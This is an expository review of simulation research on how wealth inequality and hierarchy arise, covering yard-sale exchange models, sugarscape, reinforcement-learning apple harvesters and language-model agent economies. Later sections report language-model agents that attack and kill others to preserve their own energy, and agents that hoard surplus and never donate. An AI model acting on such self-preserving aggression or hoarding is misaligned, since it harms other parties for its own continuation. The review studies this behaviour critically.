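Richards and colleagues started 1,000 simulations from a wealth distribution modelled on Great Britain's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59. Two institutions competed for members. The first redistributed wealth to reduce inequality, while the second returned it in proportion to the fees each member had paid. About 70% of the lower-class players joined the first institution, and 56% of the upper-class players joined the second.

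Overall, 39% of players joined the levelling institution, 35% joined its rival, and the rest joined neither. The levelling institution held only 3.8% of society's wealth on average, while its rival held 13.9%, about four times as much per member. When the two came into conflict, the rival usually won despite having fewer members.

Since the rules multiply each token by its owner's wealth, the rich side was likely to have an advantage. Another experiment gives a better idea of how much this matters. A government with similar levelling policies received 24.5% of every player's wealth before the first round and reduced the Gini coefficient to about 0.20. With the two competing institutions, which had to earn their power, the coefficient rose to 0.64, compared with 0.72 without any institutions.

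The policies were similar, so the difference probably comes from how the levelling side got its power. But the comparison is loose, because the government had no rival and those runs lasted 30 rounds instead of 80. A cleaner comparison would keep the unequal wealth but give every member's fee the same weight.

A head start could also decide which institution became powerful. When one of the two institutions attacked non-members without provocation, 87% of the players supported it, since staying outside was dangerous. But an attacking institution did not become strong if another was already established, because the older one defended its members.

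### What kept groups level

In the trade-and-conquest game, players who started with equal wealth did not need a strong government unless some of them were coordinated thieves. Richards and colleagues searched for the government that best served equality, average wealth or a balance of the two. Without coordinated thieves, the best governments held at most 3% of society's wealth. More powerful governments that redistributed wealth and punished stealing left the society poorer and less equal. When four of the 20 players were thieves, the best governments held between 27% and 30.5%, even though everyone started equally rich.

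The models of early farming societies also start from rough equality, on the disputed assumption that hunter-gatherers had few lasting leaders. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that present-day foragers are more egalitarian than farming societies, but cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast. If some early groups were already ranked, a model also has to explain how a ranked group could become equal.

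In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017), agents want to dominate others and resent being dominated, but have no concern for fairness. At first they form a dominance hierarchy. As their capacity for language increases, gossip helps agents who share a resentment form coalitions against whoever is on top. At a certain point, a coalition of the whole population suddenly becomes dominant, and no individual can hold the top position. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* offers a related explanation, in which better memory and greater awareness of other members' conflicts help agents build alliances large enough to restrain the strongest.

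Followers in Powers and Lehmann's model can only stay or leave, so they cannot form such coalitions. The model represents resistance by lowering the maximum increase in births that a leader can get from the surplus it keeps. When the disadvantage of leaving was held constant, leaders with less to gain evolved to keep less.

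## Whether starting wealth decides later wealth

Starting wealth can bring lasting power only if the wealth itself lasts. In some simulated economies, the agents' starting wealth soon stops mattering, while in others the rules of exchange preserve or widen the early gap. Most of the agents in these economies neither learn nor make choices, so the models isolate the effect of exchange on wealth. The language-model agents discussed later do make choices.

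### A fair bet that ruins most players

In the yard-sale model, two randomly chosen agents bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. Neither has better odds or more skill, yet nearly all the wealth ends up with one agent.

Suppose f is 0.25 and the poorer agent has 100 units. It has 125 after a win and 75 after a loss, so on average it still has 100. But one win and one loss, in either order, leave it with 93.75. The logarithm of wealth captures this effect, because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. The expected change in the poorer agent's log wealth is

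½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f) = ½ ln(1 − f²)

The expected change in the logarithm of the poorer agent's wealth is always negative, about -0.032 per trade at f = 0.25. If the agent stays the poorer party for 100 trades and wins half of them, its 100 units shrink to about 4. The average over many such agents remains 100 only because a few have long winning streaks.

The richer agent bets the same amount, but that is a smaller share of its wealth. If it is ten times as rich as the poorer agent, it risks 2.5% of its wealth, and its expected log wealth falls by only about a hundredth as much as the poorer agent's. If two agents are equally rich, neither has this advantage until luck makes one richer, and then the ratio of the richer agent's wealth to the poorer agent's tends to grow.

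Chakraborti's *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* introduced a version in which the stake is a random share of the poorer agent's money, from none to all of it. In a simulation of 1,000 agents with an average of one unit each, more than 99% had nothing after 15 million trades. Larger stakes concentrate wealth faster. Under Chakraborti's rule, the poorer agent's expected log wealth falls by 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, per trade, nearly ten times the fall at f = 0.25.

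The yard-sale model takes its name from a popular 2002 article by Brian Hayes. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, studied the equations that describe the model in a very large population and proved that without redistribution the Gini coefficient never falls and approaches 1. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, gave a short proof that one agent almost surely ends up with everything. Their proof also covers a version in which the richer agent is more likely to win.

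One agent ends up with all the wealth whatever the starting distribution, but agents that start richer are more likely to win. Because the coin is fair, each agent's share of the total, averaged over many runs, stays where it began. Each agent finishes with everything or nothing, so its chance of finishing with everything equals its starting share. An agent that begins with 30% of the wealth wins in about 30% of runs, and if 1,000 agents start equal, each wins in about one run in 1,000.

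Hayes observed that neither rich nor poor agents have a strategic reason to avoid these trades. That is true if agents care about their average gain, but agents that cared about log wealth would refuse every bet. A reinforcement learner rewarded with the money it gained or lost would earn zero on average whether it bet or stayed out, so training would give it no consistent reason to stop. Equality could last if agents were free not to trade, but the model makes them trade, so no equal distribution lasts.

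### How an economy forgets its start

Under other rules of exchange, starting wealth quickly stops affecting later wealth. Suppose two agents pool all their money and split it at random. If A brings 90 units and B brings 10, each leaves with 50 on average. Chakraborti reports that simulations of this rule reach the same distribution of money whatever the starting distribution. In the final distribution, most agents have little money, a few have a lot, and the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

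In *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction*, Banerjee (2025) extended pooling to groups of up to six and found that inequality fell as the groups grew. Under her rules, each member leaves with a random amount between zero and twice the group's average, and a large group's average is usually close to the population's average. The distribution therefore becomes closer to uniform, and a uniform distribution starting at zero has a Gini coefficient of one third.

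With pooling, a poor agent can recover in a single trade with a rich partner, whereas in the yard-sale model it can win no more than a fraction of what it already has, however rich its partner is.

Redistribution gives poor agents in the yard-sale model another way to recover. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) describes a tax that the government collects and spends on everyone, which prevents one agent from ending up with all the wealth. Boghosian and colleagues note that the Gini coefficient can then fall, because a society may start with more inequality than it would have in the long run under redistribution.

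With two agents, such a tax provably erases the effect of starting wealth eventually. Suppose a tax moves both agents 1% of the way towards an equal split after each bet. Suppose also that the simulation runs twice with the same coin tosses, and that agent A starts with 90% of the wealth in the first run and 10% in the second. A is always richer in the first run, because a larger share before a bet or a tax leaves a larger share afterwards. Fair bets don't change the average gap between A's shares in the two runs, while each tax cuts it by 1%. The gap starts at 80 percentage points and averages about half a point after 500 rounds, so the two runs become nearly indistinguishable.

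Without the tax, the average gap would stay at 80 points forever. Each copy would eventually have everything or nothing, and A would win 90% of the time from the rich start and 10% of the time from the poor one.

This proof doesn't extend directly to larger groups. But in a group of any size, the same tax brings each agent's average wealth 1% closer to the common average every round, so half of a head start disappears in about 69 rounds. With a tax of 0.01%, losing half would take about 6,900 rounds, so starting wealth would seem to last in a simulation that stopped after 100 rounds.

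The effect of starting wealth may fade just as slowly in real exchange. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, a master's thesis that has not been peer-reviewed, used about 16 million transactions in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to estimate how users' balances change. If those patterns continued unchanged, balances would settle into a distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.94, whatever the starting balances were. But the slowest-fading effect of the starting balances would shrink by only 0.0095% per transaction, so a user would need about 7,300 transactions to halve it.

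### When the rich have an edge

Even with redistribution, starting wealth may still affect later wealth if the rich also have an advantage. Wagner concludes that the initial distribution can determine how the economy develops when richer agents gain additional advantages. A two-agent example, simpler than the models in the thesis, shows how this can happen.

In this case, the stake is still 25% of the poorer agent's wealth, but the tax rises to 4%. The richer agent's chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by the square of the gap between the two agents' shares of wealth. At a 60–40 split, for example, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the richer agent wins 52% of the time. The table shows the average change in the richer agent's share of total wealth after one round, in percentage points.

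| Split | Richer agent's chance of winning | Average gain from betting | Loss to the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 50.5% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 60–40 | 52% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70–30 | 58% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 90–10 | 82% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95–5 | 90.5% | 1.01 | 1.80 |

A pair that starts at 55–45 tends to return to equality, while one that starts at 70–30 tends to move to 90–10 and stay there. The two pairs differ only in their starting wealth. Similarly, hierarchies in the later version of the Bonabeau model survive only if they begin large enough.

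These are averages, and luck can push a pair across the 60–40 line. With stakes of 25%, a single bet at that line moves 10% of the total wealth, so the starting split would not matter for long in a society like this. If the stakes and the tax were both a hundred times smaller, the line would stay in the same place, but luck would take far longer to push a pair across it. As in the bargaining models, the starting split may matter for any realistic period even if it has no effect in the very long run.

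### Employers and workers from an equal start

Agents in these models can be richer or poorer, but they don't belong to classes. In *Can rising consumption deepen inequality?*, Silveira de Borba, Anteneodo and Gonçalves (2026) study a model by Ian Wright in which agents can become employers or employees. Everyone starts unemployed with the same amount of money.

An unemployed agent picks a potential employer from all the agents that aren't employees, with probability proportional to each one's wealth. If the chosen agent can afford the wage, it becomes the employer. Agents spend random fractions of their money, and this spending goes into a common market pot. The program picks agents at random to collect sales revenue from the pot, and whatever an employee collects goes to its employer. An employer with nine workers therefore has ten chances to collect, compared with one for an agent on its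 own. Employers pay each worker a fixed wage and dismiss workers they can't afford.

These rules soon produce a small class of employers and a large class of workers. No rule determines who becomes an employer, but wealth attracts workers and workers bring in revenue, so the model is built to amplify a lead in wealth. The designer also supplied the roles of employer and employee. Who fills those roles, how many employers there are and how rich they become all emerge from the simulation.

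Silveira de Borba and colleagues tested whether the initial distribution of money affects later inequality. They let 1,000 agents reach a steady state with an average of two units each, then gave four more units to each of the poorest 20%. In a second version they gave the same amount to the richest 20%, and in a third they started everyone with the resulting average of 2.8 units. All three versions led to the same distributions of wealth and income. The degree of inequality depends mainly on the ratio of average wealth to the wage, so it changes with the total amount of money, regardless of who starts with it.

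The spending rule probably explains why the effect of starting wealth fades so quickly in the model. In the basic version, an agent spends a random fraction of its money, anywhere from none to all of it, about once a month. An agent without income would lose half its money in an average month. A one-time gift is therefore soon spent, and an employer can stay rich only by continuing to collect revenue.

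More frequent spending made the economy larger and less equal. The wage was fixed, so the income from the additional sales went to employers. In a variant where wages adjust and employees can look for better-paid jobs, the labour market could limit or increase inequality.

### Growth and unequal returns

Economic growth doesn't necessarily help poor agents catch up. *Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (Kohlrausch and Gonçalves, 2026) combines yard-sale trades with random growth in a network of 1,000 agents. A protection setting, from 0 to 0.5, improves the poorer agent's odds of winning a trade as the wealth gap between the two traders widens. At 0.01, a very poor agent wins at most 51% of its trades with a rich one, compared with up to 60% at 0.1.

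Those few percentage points can determine whether the poorer agent's wealth tends to grow or shrink. With a stake of 25%, it must win about 56% of the time to keep its expected log wealth from falling. The stakes in Kohlrausch and Gonçalves's model vary between agents, so the threshold does too, but the results show the same pattern. At the weak setting, the richest 1% ended up with everything when growth rates differed even modestly between agents. At a setting of 0.1, they held about 20% of the wealth when all agents grew at the same rate, but more than 95% when growth rates differed widely and were low on average. Faster average growth helped the poorest agents only under strong protection.

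The agents in this model begin with random amounts of wealth, and Kohlrausch and Gonçalves did not compare different starting distributions. Their results concern differences that arise during the simulation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) also focuses on continuing differences, specifically in households' investment returns.

In Wossnig's simulation, some households earn higher returns than others. About 92% of this advantage carries over from one year to the next, so half of it is gone after about eight years, though the wealth it produced can last much longer. When members of the population die, newcomers with little wealth replace them, so each fortune ends at death. Even so, without redistribution the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% hold about 24% of the wealth. Wealth taxes lower the coefficient to about 0.15, while income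 taxes that fund a basic income barely change it.

Wossnig's model excludes inherited fortunes, so it can't be used to measure how much they matter. It does show that a society can remain very unequal even as people lose the fortunes they started with, as long as new differences keep appearing. Mao and Tino's simulations of inherited ability led to a similar conclusion.

### A town run by language models

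Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The town has 762 businesses. Agents can work shifts, buy food, pay one another, write memories and invite others to talk. Some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The program accounts for every rupee, including the money that tourists bring in.

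The study has 91 usable runs. Most lasted two simulated weeks, with nine random seeds for each main condition instead of the planned 30. Four runs lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26. The table shows how closely each agent's final wealth rank matched its starting rank, where 1 means no agent changed rank.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Correlation of starting and final ranks | Agents that moved to a different fifth | Gini coefficient |
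|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If ranks had been random, 80% of agents would have moved to a different fifth of the population. Regmi and colleagues warn that a researcher running a two-week study, which is typical in this field, would conclude that the distribution was almost fixed. Ranks persisted less in all four of the 12-week runs than in any of the two-week runs.

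The two-week result is unsurprising because wages were small compared with existing wealth. Agents earned about 2,600 rupees each in wages over the two weeks, while the median agent held about 24,300. An agent that saved all its wages would have added only about a tenth of the median holding, too little to overtake anyone much richer.

Extrapolating from two weeks could also exaggerate how quickly the effect of starting wealth fades. If the correlation had continued to fall at the same rate, it would have been about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The actual figures were higher, and hardly more agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking at 26 weeks than at 12. Some of the original order might last indefinitely, but one long run isn't enough to establish that.

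#### Why the money stayed where it was

The rank correlations don't show that starting wealth caused later wealth. No condition changed the starting distribution, and agents that began rich may also have had other advantages, such as owning a business. A cash grant provides a better test. One day into some of the runs, the program gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median holding.

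Thirteen days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the extra money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, according to the studies that Regmi and colleagues cite. The head start therefore lasted because the agents spent so little of it. It didn't grow the way a lead tends to in the yard-sale model.

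Money also tended to stay with businesses once it reached them. Raising the number of tourists twelvefold increased business revenue 4.6 times, but wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance. Unlike in the employer-worker model, where a rule fixed the wage, owners here could have raised wages and prices but almost never did. Agents changed a price about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 actions.

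The Gini coefficient of the agents' wealth was about 0.67 at every level of tourism. But the wealth records seem to cover only the agents' own wallets and bank balances. Measured inequality might have increased if each owner's wealth had included the money in its business.

#### Changing the model and removing memory

Most runs used the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When Regmi and colleagues replaced it with gpt-oss-20b and kept the same nine seeds, every outcome they measured changed. The Gini coefficient rose by 6%, median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. The rate of failed economic actions also more than doubled, so some of the additional mobility may have come from these failures rather than from different choices about money.

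Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the Gini coefficient, the persistence of ranks or median wealth. The comparison used only six seeds and could have missed a moderate effect. The result still leaves doubt about whether the agents' wealth depended on anything they learned during a run. The town is better evidence of how two particular models handle money than of what self-interested learners would do.

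### When better information beats a head start

In the town, agents could stay rich by doing very little. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) put agents in betting markets where they could lose everything. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Qian published the predictions and pass marks before the runs they applied to.

In each of 40 rounds, three coin tosses determined which of eight states was true. Each agent received a signal about the tosses and divided its wealth into bets on the states. The agents that had bet on the true state shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it.

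In one market, the three agents each received a signal about the same coin. One agent's signal was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time, and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect signal finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

Betting theory predicts this concentration and its speed. If agents bet according to their beliefs, the difference between two agents' average growth in log wealth equals the difference in how much information they have. The three signals carry 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 nats of information per round. When Qian compared growth and information using beliefs the agents stated outside the live market, the difference in growth matched the difference in information to within 0.046.

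The experiment didn't vary starting wealth, but the theory also predicts its effect. The agent with the perfect signal gains 0.325 in log wealth per round on the one whose signal is wrong 10% of the time. If the less informed agent started a thousand times as rich, its lead in log wealth would be 6.9, which would disappear after about 21 rounds on average. An agent that bets everything on its signal would probably lose its lead sooner, because a signal that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 1.5% chance of being right 40 times in a row.

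If two agents have the same information and bet the same way, neither gains on the other, so a head start should last indefinitely and agents that start equal should stay equal. In another market, Qian tested the second prediction with two identical agents that saw the same coin. They finished equal in two of five runs, but split their combined wealth 75–25 and 62.5–37.5 in two others. The fifth run couldn't be scored because nobody had bet on the true state.

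Random differences between the twins' bets are enough to explain the gaps in their wealth. Qian attributes the gaps to agents betting so much on a few states that one round of different bets could ruin a twin permanently. But in both unequal runs the poorer twin still had at least a quarter of the pair's wealth, so neither had been ruined.

Under Qian's preregistered rules, the verdict on the whole study was "cannot answer". The main market predictions met their targets, but a separate experiment on how 20 agents respond to competing incentives never produced the conditions needed to test its formula, which ruled out an overall pass. The live-market results come from a second attempt, because the program could read only 36% of the bets in the first.

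### Staying rich and controlling others

Nearly all these results are about which agents hold the wealth. A rich agent has power only if its wealth changes what other agents can do. In the yard-sale model, wealth mostly doesn't have this effect. A poor agent bets the same fraction of its own wealth however much richer its partner is, and the rich partner can't choose whom to trade with, refuse a trade or set its terms.

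Kohlrausch and Gonçalves's network comes a little closer, because richer agents are more likely to form links. If one agent holds all the wealth, it also ends up with all the connections, as in the star network described earlier. An agent at the centre of a network would normally control routing, but this one cannot block a trade or charge for it.

In Qian's markets, the odds move towards an agent's beliefs as its share of the wealth grows, which changes what the others can win. But a rich agent can't stop anyone from betting or tell them how to bet.

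The employer-worker model has a much clearer relation of control. In the version with fixed wages, the employer receives the worker's sales revenue, and the worker can't leave for another job. The arrangement ends only when the employer can no longer afford the wage. Still, a formula makes all hiring and dismissal decisions, so the employer benefits from the relation without directing it. In the version with adjustable wages, workers can leave, much as followers can leave a greedy leader in Powers and Lehmann's model.

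The town's business owners can set wages and prices. The starting set-up gives them that authority, but they rarely used it. The agents also had little chance to build other kinds of influence. About 97% of invitations to talk failed in the Qwen runs, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join.

Researchers could use the grant to test whether money alone brings influence, because the program chose the recipients at random. Regmi and colleagues have released records of every transaction, action and conversation. These could show whether recipients hired more workers or received more invitations than agents without a grant. If they did either, that would suggest that wealth had started to change relations between agents, even if everyone's wealth rank stayed the same.

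## Hoarding and exclusion when resources are scarce

In most of the simulated economies, a poor agent can keep trading indefinitely, but agents that live off food can starve. If they share a supply that runs low, one agent may take or guard food that another needs, so wealth can more easily turn into power over others.

### Sugar on two hills

In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) put agents of this kind on a grid called the sugarscape. Each site holds sugar up to its own capacity, and the sugar regrows after a harvest. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes the original layout as two regions with a capacity of 4, surrounded by rings with capacities of 3, 2 and 1.

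Agents differ in how far they can see (vision) and how much sugar they burn per step (metabolism). Each agent moves to the best free site in view and harvests the sugar there. All agents follow this rule and never learn. They store any sugar they don't burn, with no upper limit.

The distribution of wealth starts out roughly symmetrical and ends up highly skewed. Income (each agent's harvest minus its metabolism) is much less skewed, so much of the inequality in wealth must come from small differences in income that add up over a lifetime.

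Epstein and Axtell describe how ability and location contribute to wealth without giving percentages. Agents with above-average wealth often combine high vision with low metabolism, and the very richest must also start high on the sugarscape and live a long time. A percentage split would be hard to interpret because these causes reinforce one another. High vision helps an agent most when a rich region is within sight, and low metabolism saves more sugar the longer the agent lives.

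Starting sugar has a smaller direct effect. In Runestone Academy's version, 400 agents begin with 5 to 25 units and burn 1 to 4 per step. If two agents harvest equal amounts but one burns 1 unit per step and the other burns 4, the first makes up even the largest possible gap in starting sugar within seven steps. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* reports that the median agent later holds about 20 units, the top quarter hold about 40 or more, and the richest holds over 150. No agent started with more than 25, so the richest agent gathered most of its wealth during the run. Still, an agent that starts with 5 units and burns 4 per step has to find food almost immediately, so starting sugar can affect which agents survive long enough to get rich.

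It matters more when agents can inherit. Epstein told MIT Technology Review that inherited sugar protects agents with poor natural endowments from selection.

In *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, Stevenson (2021) removed the differences in both ability and terrain. His agents have identical vision and metabolism, start with nothing, and forage on a grid where every cell has the same capacity. They breed and die, and in two versions he let natural selection act on how readily they bred. Over 100 runs of each, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.69 when the population was stable and 0.73 when it fluctuated chaotically.

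A high Gini coefficient therefore doesn't require unequal ability or uneven terrain. We can't infer from this how much they contributed to the original skew, because frequent births also produce inequality. Newborns have nothing, while older agents have had time to save.

Agents that arrived early also had a large advantage. When agents bred slowly, the founders in Stevenson's simulation built up stores on a nearly empty landscape before the population reached its limit. Those stores shrank so slowly that the distribution of wealth took more than 35,000 cycles to stabilize.

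### When a store becomes a hoard

Dividing an agent's store by what it consumes per step gives how long it could survive without gathering, which helps distinguish a hoard from a sensible reserve. If that time is much longer than any shortage the agent could plausibly face, the need to survive shortages doesn't explain the whole store.

A researcher can test whether an agent's excess resources deprive others by giving them to starving agents in a rerun of the simulation. If the excess was depriving them, more should survive. Another test is to guarantee an agent's survival and see whether it keeps taking resources.

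The richest agent in Runestone Academy's version could live on its 150 units for between 38 and 150 steps, depending on its metabolism. This seems like more than it needs on a landscape where sugar regrows steadily. Sugarscape agents are programmed to harvest everything they find, however much they already have, so their continued taking is evidence only of that rule. It's also unclear whether the taking deprives others, because no other agent can harvest an occupied site, even if the occupant leaves some of the sugar. Occupying a good site may exclude others more than storing the sugar does.

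Stevenson's results show that the Gini coefficient can be misleading here. In the stable version with natural selection, wealth was very unequal, but about 859 agents held only 504 units between them. The average agent had saved about 0.6 units, a fifth of the 3 units of food it burned each cycle, so most agents had almost nothing to hoard.

### Learning to remove rivals

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied agents that learn to collect apples on a two-dimensional map. Each agent earns a reward only for the apples it collects itself. Apples regrow faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If agents strip an area completely, nothing grows back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

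Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. A hit earns no reward and takes time the shooter could have spent collecting. Each agent sees only part of the map and trains its own neural network by Q-learning, independently of the others.

On an open map, the agents' behaviour went through three phases:

- *Naivety*, up to about episode 900. Agents at first moved at random, then learned to head for areas with more apples. The beam brought no benefit, so they quickly stopped using it, and apples remained plentiful.

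- *Tragedy*, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents became so good at collecting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

- *Maturity*, from about episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. They gradually started using the beam when apples were more plentiful too, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

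The conflict helped the apples recover because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at once. Each hit removes an agent for 2.5% of an episode, so 40 hits have about the same effect on the apples as removing one agent for the whole episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable ways of harvesting.

Every agent can shoot, so this conflict doesn't by itself require a hierarchy. To study the incentives, the researchers simplified the game to a choice between a policy that uses the beam and one that doesn't. Late in training, using the beam earned an agent more regardless of how many others used it. The stable outcome was therefore that every agent used it, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it. In this simplified game, at least, the payoffs did not force agents into different roles.

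### Walls and the first agent to use them

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to see whether it would learn to keep the others out of an area. The agent took over a small territory and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. It collected more apples than they did. People playing a similar game in a laboratory have also divided the resource into territories.

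That agent had better equipment from the start. In another experiment, all the agents had the beam and only the map varied. Walls divided it into regions, some with a single entrance that one agent could guard. Other versions had more openings or no interior walls.

Inequality was higher on maps where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where some regions had more apples than others, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps where territory was hard to defend. No agent started with a better beam or a higher rank, so chance seems to have determined which agent gained control of territory.

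The equality measure in these experiments, E, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of apples each agent collects in an episode, so 1 means every agent collected the same amount. E can be high even when one agent is far ahead. For example, it is 0.87 when one of twelve agents collects three times as much as each of the others. E also does not measure whether the same agent leads from one episode to the next. The evidence for a lasting advantage comes from individual agents' rewards during training.

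These agents don't eat the apples and can't starve, so it is unclear what taking more than they need would mean. The apples an owner leaves uncollected also help new ones grow. But guarding a territory resembles hoarding in that other agents go without. One could test why an owner guards its territory by capping the reward, so that after a certain number of apples an agent gains nothing by collecting more. If the owner kept guarding for the rest of the episode after reaching the cap, the reward from more apples would not explain why.

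The exclusion lasted, but the resulting hierarchy was probably shallow. One owner above many outsiders looks more like the star network described earlier than a hierarchy with many ranks, though the equality measure can't show whether the outsiders were ranked among themselves.

This early result came from one learning algorithm. The simulations from 2025 and 2026 described next used language-model agents in different environments, so they neither confirm nor overturn it. In those simulations, agents could attack rivals or withhold help but had no walls to defend.

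### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and each food source provides 50. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

The prompt gives no goal, but it includes the rules that agents die if their energy drops below zero and that they can "attack and kill" others to get energy. Milder wording produced similar behaviour in preliminary experiments. The agents knew from the prompt that killing was a way to get energy, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents had to learn what the beam was useful for.

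In simulations with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini shared little and frequently tried to reproduce.

In the extreme test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

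| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

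Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80% in this test, and five of the eight models never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami report rates above 80% in "the strongest models" in their abstract. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are larger than the mini and Haiku models, don't fit that pattern.

The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have a rate as high as 46%. Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one under the game prompt falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

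The attacks in this test were not hoarding. Agents used 1 unit per step, so stealing a full 20 units would keep an agent alive for only 20 more steps, and there was no food to find in that time. An attack also could not produce a ranking, because the victim died.

In a simulation with plenty of food, one agent had a large store that wasn't a hoard. It held 343 units, enough to stay put for 343 steps, and could see ten food sources nearby, but it chose to stay where it was and took none of them. The agent had more than it needed for the moment, but so much food was available that its store probably deprived nobody.

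### Relatives, strangers and old savers

Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, gave agents a reason to treat one another differently. In each run, 50 GPT-4o-mini agents started with equal sugar, vision and metabolism. Each also had a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that its offspring inherited with a small mutation. The researchers told agents in the prompt that the more two agents' genes differed, the more aggressive they were towards each other.

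Genetic difference had almost no effect on whether agents attacked, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in those decisions. Among agents with neighbours in reach, the average genetic difference was 0.645 for those that attacked and 0.606 for those that did something else. In Lee's simulations, by contrast, visible group labels alone made agents trust their own group more. The comparison is loose because Lee measured trust, not attacks, and used different models.

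Attacks made up less than 5% of decisions, but they may have caused a large share of the deaths. There were about 4,500 attacks in 135 runs, or roughly 33 per run, and although some may have failed, every completed attack killed one of the two agents. At most about a fifth of the population was left at the end, even on the richest maps.

The rules also amplify any lead in wealth. An agent's strength in a fight is its sugar plus a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent that is more than one unit richer always wins, and the winner takes all the loser's sugar. Agents don't know this rule and can't see how much sugar others have. Even so, they attacked more often when they were much richer than their neighbour, and attackers won 58.5% of the time. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned from earlier victories, which the program records in their memories. That would resemble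 the winner effect in animals.

Some agents became so rich that the sugar they burned to stay alive was negligible, but instead of hoarding, they tended to stop foraging and took less as they grew older. Agents moved in 65–75% of their decisions during their first five steps and in only 20–35% after step 100. They also attacked less often with age. A cell regrows at most half a unit of sugar per step, while agents burn between 0.5 and 2, so an agent that stays on one cell can't keep adding to its store and usually has to live off it.

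The fights were scattered and did not form a lasting dominance order. In both of these language-model worlds, the loser of a fight dies, so no pair can develop a dominance relation. In Perolat and colleagues' simulation, agents hit by the beam came back after 25 steps, so the owner could exclude the same rivals repeatedly.

### Paying for every word

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters lose energy with every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. They gain energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and shut down when their energy runs out. A donation from another agent can reactivate them.

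Each run had 30 rounds, with 12 new jobs per round. Hansen and colleagues prompted agents to survive and, in the competitive version, to maximise their own energy. They repeated each condition with the same five random seeds.

In the basic competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every run, while the two larger ones always shut down, after an average of 14 and 5 rounds. Larger models use more energy per token (1.5 times as much for the largest as for the smallest), but this explains only part of the difference. When energy use per token was set equal for all models, the largest still used 2.3 times as much energy as the small Gemma model, apparently because it generated more tokens.

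The surviving models gained more energy than they used, leaving a surplus equal to between 4 and 13 rounds of their usual energy use. They never donated any of it, though a donation would have reactivated the larger models. This looks like hoarding, although the prompt had told agents to maximise their own energy. With 12 jobs for five agents, the larger models failed mainly because of their own energy use.

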